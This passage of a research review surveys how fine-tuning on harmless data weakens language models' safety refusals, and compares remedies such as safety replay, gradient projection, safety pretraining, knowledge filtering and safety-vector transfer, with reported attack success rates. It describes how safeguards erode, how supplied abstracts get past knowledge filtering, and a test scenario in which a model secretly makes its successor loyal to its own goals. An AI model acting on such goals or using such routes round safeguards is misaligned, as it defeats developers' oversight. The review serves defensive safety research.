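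The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. According to the paper, a specially protected version of the medical model refused 96% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its replies received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Both figures can be right only if the judge rated many refusals as that harmful.

### Several domains in a row

A company may adapt the same model more than once. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples and three passes for each. In an extended run they added finance and general science. Their safety score, where higher is better, is the average of three percentages:

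safety = (R + T + (100 − B)) / 3

R is the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, T is truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and B is a measure of social bias.

| Stage | Safety score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.4 | |
| After medicine | 78.3 | −13.1 |
| After law | 61.5 | −16.8 |
| After code | 43.6 | −17.9 |
| After finance | 32.7 | −10.9 |
| After science | 24.9 | −7.8 |

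The order of training on medicine, law and code hardly mattered, with final scores ranging only from 40.5 to 44.9 across all six orders. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three domains.

This score reflects refusals less than it appears to. Going from refusing everything to refusing nothing would lower it by only 33.3 points, but it fell by 47.8 over the first three domains, so truthfulness or bias must also have become much worse. The starting score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, the model would need at least 74% on TruthfulQA to reach it. Gemma 2 9B, a newer and larger model, scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA in the experiment by Wollschläger and colleagues, although scoring methods for that test vary.

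Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three chat models on general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The attack success rate on AdvBench, which measures compliance with harmful requests, averaged 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1% before this training, and 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2%. Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6%. These results confirm that training on a sequence of harmless tasks can seriously weaken safety, but the rates varied too widely from stage to stage to show that the damage grows steadily.

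### Continued pretraining on raw text

These results all come from fine-tuning on prompts paired with answers. Continued pretraining uses raw text without user turns or a chat template, and often much more text than 5,000 short examples contain.

None of the studies above measured a chat model's refusals before and after training on a known number of raw-text tokens, and their figures can't substitute for that measurement. Work on particular languages, medicine or finance may contain such measurements.

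It isn't obvious whether further training on raw text would weaken a chat model's refusals. It might not, because raw text doesn't teach a model to comply with requests and isn't formatted like a chat. In Budathoki's distillation experiments, students trained in a plain format kept more of their refusals in the chat format than in the plain one. But raw text also resembles the data the model was trained on before it learned to refuse reliably, so a long run might gradually undo chat training in general.

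Researchers could save checkpoints after, for example, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens and test each for refusals, over-refusal and ordinary instruction following. A control run on general web text would separate the effect of the domain from the effect of more training. For a new language, they would need to test harmful requests in both the old language and the new one, because greater fluency can itself make harmful replies more common, as happened with Qwen in Swahili.

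### Overwritten openings and conflicting gradients

One possible explanation for the fine-tuning results is shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers that begin helpfully could then make a refusal's opening words less likely. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) supports the premise that safety training is often shallow. It found this pattern in two preference-based safety training methods, while supervised training on specially extended examples spread the change more evenly.

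Other work has looked at what fine-tuning does to these tokens. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), unprotected fine-tuning made the model's later layers predict agreement and code in place of refusal words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a method that limits changes to safety-related tokens. It reduced harmful output on one test to 1.0%, compared with 84.5% when the researchers only added safe examples, but task accuracy was 3 points lower. Both training sets appear to have contained harmful examples, which teach compliance directly, so neither result shows what harmless data does.

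An experiment with harmless data fits this explanation less well. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B their own safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned separate copies on three tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, was 66.0% after math problems and 46.4% after coding tasks, but only 6.2% after labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

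The sentiment task did the least damage to safety, even though its labels are so short that it trained the model on little except how a reply begins. Changing how replies begin is evidently not enough by itself. Film reviews may be too unlike harmful requests for the change to carry over.

Another explanation concerns the direction of each training step. A step that improves the new task may also raise the model's loss on safety examples. Alssum and colleagues tested a method called A-GEM that removes this conflict. It compares the task gradient g with the gradient s from a stored set of safety examples. If their dot product g·s is negative, a step that helps the task would hurt safety, so A-GEM replaces g with

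g′ = g − (g·s / s·s) s

For example, if s = (1, 1) and g = (−2, 1), then g·s = −1 and s·s = 2. The corrected gradient is (−1.5, 1.5), whose dot product with s is zero. A small step along it still helps the task but leaves the safety loss unchanged.

With this correction, the attack success rate after math training was 0.9% instead of 66.0%. A-GEM trains the model to refuse only as much as is needed to cancel the conflict, so this is fairly strong evidence that conflicting gradients caused most of the loss of safety in this model.

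Guo and colleagues found something similar across their three domains. They used 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affected safe behavior, about eight per layer on average, and removed those directions from the task gradients. The final safety score rose from 43.6 to 79.6. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control, because any restriction on training might preserve some safety.

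Conflicting gradients and shallow alignment are compatible, because the gradients could conflict mainly on the opening tokens of a response. None of these experiments measures the conflict token by token.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation. They argue that models are elastic, meaning further training tends to pull them back toward their pretraining behavior because pretraining used far more data than safety training did.

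They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so text that the model predicts well takes less space. If a model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9 after a harmful request, the word takes 0.15 bits. If later training lowers the probability to 0.3, the word takes 1.74 bits.

Ji and colleagues consider a model that compresses three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a still smaller amount of new data D₃. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Their theorem states that both increase as D₃ grows, and that

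dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃| / |D₂| and k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The vertical bars give a dataset's size, and Θ means the two sides are equal up to constant factors. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, new training worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pretraining data. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

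The theorem makes some strong assumptions. It describes a model that fits all three datasets together, while developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that each one's probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common replies and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

In their main experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models with more positive training started out writing more positive text but lost that tendency faster. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models approaching their pretraining behavior. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe conversations. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama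 with more pretraining.

The second dataset in this experiment taught the opposite of the first, so the experiment doesn't test harmless fine-tuning. A model that initially produces more positive text also has more room to decline, so a faster initial drop is weak evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior.

Ji and colleagues also saved three checkpoints during ordinary fine-tuning and trained them on one another's outputs. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse. They conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's outputs are.

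Bach and colleagues ran a better test of harmless data. They measured the length of the gradient that each Dolly example produced, which indicates how strongly training on that example would change the weights. They then trained copies of two chat models on the 3,000 examples with the longest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random.

| Training examples | Attack success rate, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Attack success rate, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Llama's distance from pretrained model | Llama's distance from original chat model |
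|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 | | |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the models' predictions. The most damaging examples left Llama closest to its pretrained version, as elasticity predicts, and Qwen showed the same pattern. But pretrained models refuse much less, so losing refusals for any reason could bring a chat model's predictions closer to theirs. The team also found that the longest gradients lined up only slightly better with the path back to the pretrained weights in parts of the last layer, and no better in the middle layers.

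The theorem also doesn't predict which data will disturb safety training, though elasticity may explain why safety training is easy to disturb in general. The theorem depends on the amount of new data, but here equal numbers of examples from the same dataset did very different amounts of harm. Longer texts can't explain the difference, because the examples with the largest gradients tended to have short answers. Short answers aren't always harmful either, since the sentiment labels in Alssum's experiment did little damage.

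*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that models whose pretraining included safety measures became only marginally less safe after fine-tuning on harmless math problems.

### Replaying safety examples

The most obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Alssum and colleagues tested a version called dark experience replay (DER). It stores some safety prompts along with z, the raw scores that the original model gave to each possible next token, and minimizes

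L = L_task + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − z‖²)

Here f(x) is the current model's scores on a stored prompt x, and λ sets how much weight they get. The model therefore has to keep its old predictions on those prompts while it learns the task. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the task data, or 250 for math.

The table compares replay with A-GEM and two methods that constrain updates without using safety examples during the new training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's final activations on the task data close to the original's. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that most affected safety training. All figures are percentages, and task scores are the share of problems solved.

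| Method | Math, attack success rate | Math, task score | Code, attack success rate | Code, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER and A-GEM preserved nearly all of the refusals and lowered task performance by less than 3 points. LwF did almost as well without safety examples. EWC did little to preserve safety after math training, and after code training it protected refusals partly by preventing the model from learning the task. Merging the safety-trained and math-trained models afterward was less effective than replay, leaving an attack success rate of 16.0%.

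Replay has worked much less well in other studies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of highly harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the data lowered the rate only to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. When Guo and colleagues replaced about 10% of each domain's data with safety examples, the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8, compared with 43.6 without the replacement.

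A likely reason is that Alssum's team replayed examples from the same data that had made the model safe. Someone who downloads a chat model usually doesn't have its safety training data and must use examples from another source, as the other two teams did. Refusal examples also do little for truthfulness or bias, which make up two thirds of Guo's score.

Replay may also increase over-refusal. In separate runs with some harmful examples in the training data, models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that looked risky, while LwF models refused at most 3%. Alssum and colleagues don't give the rate for the safety-trained model before these runs, so it isn't clear whether replay added needless refusals or preserved old ones.

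### Constraining updates and choosing examples

Guo's full method removes safety-related directions from the task gradients and penalizes changes in the model's predictions on safety examples. After training on each domain, it checks the refusal rate and briefly retrains the model on safety examples if the rate has fallen by more than 5%. The table shows results after training on medicine, law and code. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes conflicts between task and safety gradients.

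| Method | Llama-2, safety | Llama-2, task average | Mistral, safety | Mistral, task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

SafeAnchor kept about 93% of the original safety score and lost at most 1.5 points of task performance. Most of the benefit came from restricting the gradients. The check after each domain used prompts from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks in the final score, but it added only 1.5 points, so this overlap probably didn't inflate the result much. After all five domains, SafeAnchor's score was 81.6, compared with 24.9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

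Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard freezes the original weights, trains small modules that edit the activations, and penalizes edits along refusal directions. After medical training, its attack success rate was 4.0 to 5.2%, compared with 33 to 38% for LoRA. Its medical accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for LoRA. The runs differed in training method as well as in the penalty, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect.

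Bach and colleagues select which examples to train on instead of adding safety examples or special constraints. From each batch, their method drops examples with unusually high or low loss and keeps the 20% with gradients closest to the median. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four stages, with the average task score in parentheses. Orthogonal LoRA (O-LoRA) trains each new task in different weight directions from earlier tasks.

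| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 (59.1) | 44.2 (46.5) | 16.6 (54.2) |
| Random examples | 31.1 (58.9) | 31.9 (46.8) | 11.8 (55.0) |
| EWC | 17.4 (59.5) | 40.2 (46.2) | 14.1 (55.0) |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 (55.7) | 23.3 (47.9) | 6.8 (58.8) |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2 (60.9) | 18.3 (46.4) | 6.0 (58.1) |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4 (60.1) | 13.3 (44.5) | 3.0 (56.3) |

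Selecting examples near the median greatly reduced harmful compliance, and task scores stayed the same or improved. Some of the reduction came from training on less data. For Llama, random selection alone achieved almost half of it. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved more safety but lowered task scores by 1 to 2 points. Computing all the gradients increased the computation needed for training by 51%.

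Even with the selected examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests about five times as often as the original models. Selection is therefore most useful to developers without suitable safety data. Those with the original safety examples would probably do better with DER or A-GEM, although Alssum and colleagues tested those methods on only one new task at a time.

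## Putting safety into pretraining

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the refusals that a developer adds at the end of training. They might last longer if the model learned them earlier, while it was still learning language and facts. *Safety Pretraining* describes the main test of this idea, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM.

### SafeLM's training data

SafeLM's developers gave each web document a risk score from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model and a smaller classifier both scored the document, and the higher score counted. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. (One model that the team tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm.)

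Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote those that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context about the harm. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, explaining why. The developers then turned those dialogues into educational articles, so that the training data would also contain the moral lesson outside a conversation.

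The rewritten documents alone came to over 100 billion tokens, far more text than safety post-training normally uses.

### SafeLM and SmolLM2 after math training

In October 2026, *Can Native Safety Travel?* compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size and design with ordinary pretraining. Both models had the same safety post-training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned each for one pass over GSM8K's math problems. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, before and after the math training.

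| Harmful requests | SafeLM | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.62 → 2.19 | 3.12 → 15.00 |
| TDC | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.00 → 20.00 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.00 → 1.00 | 5.00 → 17.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.19 → 4.62 |
| Average | 0.16 → 0.80 | 2.58 → 14.16 |

The average rose about fivefold in both models, but SafeLM started so low that its increase was only a few replies. SafeLM was less resistant when the new training data was partly harmful. When unsafe answers made up 20% of the examples, it complied with 23.2% of a separate set of unsafe questions.

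SafeLM was also much less capable than SmolLM2, averaging 27.42% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.00%. On two of the four it did little better than guessing. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would average 25%, and 21.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would average 20%. It solved 5.3% of the GSM8K problems, while SmolLM2 solved 31.8%.

### Does low competence explain the low rate?

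SafeLM's low attack success rate could partly reflect this weakness, but its developers reported no loss of ability. SafeLM averaged 42.9% on nine tests, compared with 42.8% for a model they had trained on unfiltered web text.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. On the four tests used in the October study, SafeLM's developers report average scores of 28.5% for the safety-trained model and 27.7% for the unfiltered one. Both are close to the October figure for SafeLM. The safety data therefore doesn't seem to have made SafeLM weak, because the unfiltered model was just as weak. SmolLM2 was much stronger than either, probably because its developers trained it on far more text.

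SafeLM and SmolLM2 therefore differ in more than their safety data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that data. The developers' own models make a better comparison because they have nearly equal ability. The table shows the attack success rates against them after safety post-training and then math training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
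| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1 | |
| Educational articles also added | 20.0 | 42.9 |

The full set of safety data roughly halved harmful compliance without changing ability. Low competence also can't be enough to produce a low compliance rate, since an equally weak model complied with 38.8% of the requests. It may still contribute, because multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of how well a model writes, and neither study reports how many of SafeLM's replies were unusable. The October study provides more direct evidence. After SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM, its safety behavior became more resistant to math training and it kept its general ability.

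Surprisingly, removing all the risky documents made the model less safe than leaving them in (second row of the table). The developers think a model that has never read about harmful subjects doesn't learn how to respond to them.

The two studies also got very different results on the same four sets of requests, and the gap is unexplained. The developers' model complied with 20.0% of requests after math training, while the released SafeLM complied with 0.80% in the October tests. The October team may have fine-tuned the model more gently or sampled its replies differently. Either way, the size of SafeLM's advantage depends heavily on the details of the test.

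The developers got their lowest figure, 8.4%, with an additional technique. They scattered a special warning token through unsafe passages in the pretraining text, so that the model learned to predict the token near harmful content. As the model writes, a method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the token. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them in ordinary software would not get this filtering, so the 20.0% figure is a better guide to what the weights alone preserve.

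The introduction to *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but the paper's results show no such loss on 300 harmless requests that sounded risky.

### Starting at the beginning or later

SafeLM's pretraining included safety data from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including several of the SafeLM researchers, asked whether that was the best time to introduce it. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, they trained each model only on the safest documents.

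The best time to introduce the safety data depended on the decoding method. With ordinary sampling, the models that first received the data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the model that never received it was the least safe. After post-training and then math training, starting at 20% gave the lowest attack success rate. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had trained longer on linking the warning token to harmful text.

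Probes on the models' activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when pretraining included safety data from the start. However, those models didn't refuse most often under ordinary sampling.

A model that starts reading safety data earlier also reads more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language before it can benefit from safety data, but they didn't test this.

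### Missing knowledge

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two listed specialist terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A second version used a trained classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of pretraining.

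The researchers measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous information. They excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 34 to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder format that doesn't show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability.

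Further training should be less likely to restore missing knowledge by accident than to undo a refusal. A model that refuses usually still has the information, while a model that never learned a fact won't learn it from math problems or cooking conversations. Consistent with this, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes a hazardous subject.

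Training on the missing subject is a more serious threat, and it could happen innocently if a company continued pretraining on biomedical papers. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of specialist biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training defenses did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms. Continued pretraining can involve billions of tokens, which they didn't test.

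Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what filtering had removed. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses worked when the team both trained a model on the subject and gave it the abstract.

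A filtered model may also try to help with a dangerous request instead of refusing, and get the answer wrong. A judge without expert knowledge could count that reply as harmful. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or complying with requests, which require no rare knowledge. They tested this on a filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model from the SafeLM project, apparently one trained without the project's rewritten documents and refusals. It was only slightly harder than its unfiltered counterpart to make unsafe by fine-tuning, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. This agrees with the SafeLM developers' finding that removing risky text doesn't by itself make a model refuse.

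### Reading about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from research papers to films about murderous robots. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They added synthetic stories, articles and papers to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, at about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems in these documents behaved well in high-stakes situations in one version of the data and badly in another.

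The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often a model chose the bad action.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows misalignment rates after post-training, in percent, measured without a system prompt.

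| Documents added to pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 34.9 |
| Good AI behavior, throughout | 9 | 13.2 |
| Good AI behavior, last 50 billion tokens | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Good AI behavior, extra final stage | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Bad AI behavior, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Bad AI behavior, extra final stage | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Documents about good behavior made a difference of 36 points before post-training and 21.7 points afterward, so about 60% of the effect remained. The result was similar on questions for which the team had written no matching documents, where the difference fell from 34 points to 19.6.

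The extra final stage contained only 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, yet the model trained this way ended with a misalignment rate almost as low as that of the model given synthetic documents throughout. This is evidence against the idea that safety must be learned early. But the improvement was less stable when added at the end. Post-training raised the misalignment rate by about 14 points in that model, compared with about 4 points in the model given the documents throughout. The second model was also trained on about ten times as many synthetic documents, so its greater stability may come from the larger number of documents rather than the earlier start.

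The model trained on documents about bad behavior throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the model with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to target. The same kind of documents did lasting damage when they came at the end.

The team also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed the same, with no sign of the return to pretraining behavior that Ji and colleagues' elasticity theory predicts. But this was also true of the model with no added documents, so the result doesn't show that the documents gave extra protection. In another test, fine-tuning on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice made all the models broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data.

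These figures measure stated choices between two options, which are very different from refusing real requests or acting safely with tools. The baseline was also fairly weak. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size that Tice and colleagues did not modify, scored 15.2% on the same questions, about as well as their best models. The added documents lowered average ability by 2 to 4 points.

### Small models and few independent tests

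These models are small, with 1.7 or 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful text from pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. So it is unclear whether the results hold for much larger models, which also go through far more post-training.

Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost $35,000, so they couldn't afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. The four pretraining studies also come from only two overlapping groups of researchers. Tice and colleagues use the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline, and the two papers share an author.

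The October 2026 study provides the best outside check. Besides testing SafeLM, it fine-tuned a *Deep Ignorance* model on GSM8K and found that the model's WMDP-Bio score barely changed, from 24.6% to 25.2%. The comparison was a model that had already learned the knowledge the benchmark tests and was then treated with a method meant to erase it. After the same math training, that model's score rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. These tests confirm that the released models behave roughly as their developers described, but they can't show that another team would get the same result by repeating the pretraining.

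The follow-up training was also narrow, mostly a single pass over school math problems. *Can Native Safety Travel?* lists merging, pruning and quantization among the changes researchers still need to test, so SafeLM's resistance to fine-tuning is little evidence of how a 4-bit or merged copy would behave.

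## Moving safety training to a different base model

A developer who replaces the pretrained model underneath a chat assistant usually starts with weights that have had no safety training. The developer can repeat the old post-training on the new model, add the old model's task vector to the new weights, or distill the old model into the new one. These options have different requirements, including a suitable tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers often differ between model families.

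| Method | Architecture | Tokenizer | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the post-training | Any | Any | The original safety and instruction data |
| Add the old task vector | Same as the old model, with similar weights | Same, or leave out the layers tied to the vocabulary | None |
| Distill from the old model | Any | Any, but different tokenizers need alignment | Prompts and, for the method below, the teacher's token probabilities |

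The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Native Safety Travel?*, in which Shang, Zhang and colleagues used SafeLM to teach three ordinary pretrained models. Nearly all the resulting models looked safe at first, but after one pass of training on a set of math problems, some complied with harmful requests three times as often as others.

### Repeating the post-training

Safety training can be repeated on any base model, and doing so reliably restores ordinary refusals. Shang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B the same safety post-training as SmolLM2-1.7B. On the same four sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 0.55% for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.47% for Llama-3-8B, both lower than SmolLM2's.

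After math training, the rates were 18.74% and 16.66%, both higher than SmolLM2's. A developer who upgraded from SmolLM2 to Llama and repeated the recipe would have seen better safety results at release but worse ones after someone fine-tuned the model.

As with replay, the main obstacle is getting the original safety data, which is one reason to try moving the weight changes themselves.

### Adding the old task vector

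Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took the task vector of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which they called a chat vector, and added it to models with continued pretraining in another language:

θ_new chat = θ_new base + (θ_old chat − θ_old base)

Their main new base model was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they had trained further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text. They also used Chinese-LLaMA, an existing model. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the replies to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven areas, such as insults, crime and privacy. The table shows averages across the seven areas, and "fine-tuned" means trained on Chinese instructions and answers.

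| Model | Unsafe replies (%) | Replies in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese Llama, fine-tuned | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| With the chat vector instead | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned, then given the chat vector | 3.4 | 100 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 1.7 | 100 |
| With the chat vector instead | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| With half the chat vector instead | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuned, then given half the chat vector | 0.4 | 100 |

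In the Traditional Chinese model, adding the vector after fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe replies. Chinese-LLaMA with the full vector was also very safe, but it often reverted to English and answered in Chinese only about a fifth of the time. Halving the vector corrected the language but removed much of the safety gain, so some of the apparent transfer may have depended on the model switching to the language of its original safety training. Fine-tuning in Chinese first, then adding half the vector, avoided both problems.

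Huang and colleagues also tried the opposite order, starting from Meta's chat model and training it on the Chinese text and instructions. The resulting model gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% when they added the vector at the end. This suggests that the further training made the chat model less safe, although they don't report its rate on this test before the Chinese training. They also couldn't compare adding the vector with repeating Meta's training in Chinese, because they didn't have Meta's data.

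When the vocabularies differed, as with a Chinese model built on Mistral, the researchers left out the layers that convert tokens to and from activations and scaled the rest of the vector by half before adding it. The resulting model gave more helpful answers than the chat version made by the Chinese model's developers. The paper has no safety results for this model or the Korean one.

All of these new base models were closely related to the old ones. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved updates between successive releases, Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Adding the 3.0 chat update to the pretrained 3.1 model raised its score for following explicit instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's 3.1 chat model. Its score on GSM8K's math problems rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below the 86.5% of Meta's chat model.

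To find out when this works, the team fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on math and applied each checkpoint's update to the others. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of the GSM8K problems without any update. The update from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, higher than fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. The update from the earliest checkpoint lowered it to 19.6%. An update that helps one base model can therefore badly harm another with the same architecture if their weights are too far apart.

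Lin and colleagues report only tests of ability, so it is unknown whether their transferred updates also carried over refusals. The large gain in following instructions isn't reassuring by itself, since a model that follows instructions better but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests would be more dangerous. Extending the experiment would be easy, because the models are public and it only requires testing the combined Llama for refusals. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes another way to move fine-tuning to a new model version without retraining or extra data, but leaves transfer between versions with different numbers of layers to future work.

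### Safety vectors within one architecture

Better safety measurements exist for the related problem of restoring refusals to a specialist model. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of a chat model's weights that makes it safe. They took the safe model's weights, subtracted those of a copy that had lost its refusals, and added the difference to specialists with the same architecture.

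The method limits the length of this safety vector, by default to one tenth the length of the specialist's own update. It then shrinks the vector further in layers where its main directions overlap with those of the specialist's update. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, with the task score in parentheses, for this method and for RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety vector more simply.

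| Llama-3-8B specialist | No safety vector | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 (67.4) | 2.0 (61.6) | 4.6 (64.7) |
| Math | 47.1 (59.7) | 4.2 (44.3) | 1.8 (59.9) |
| Medicine | 8.3 (73.7) | 23.3 (61.7) | 0.9 (73.6) |

EnchTable made all three specialists much safer with little loss of skill. The simpler method made the medical model less safe than it was with no vector, so adding a vector that represents safety doesn't guarantee a safer model. Scaling was essential, since the code model's unsafe rate stayed at about 80% when Wu and colleagues left scaling out.

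The paper describes the method as working across architectures, and the method also made a Qwen and a Mistral specialist model safer. But each architecture needed its own safety vector, taken from a model that was already safe, so these experiments don't test whether safety training can be moved to a different base model. A developer with a new architecture and no safe version of it would have no model to take the vector from.

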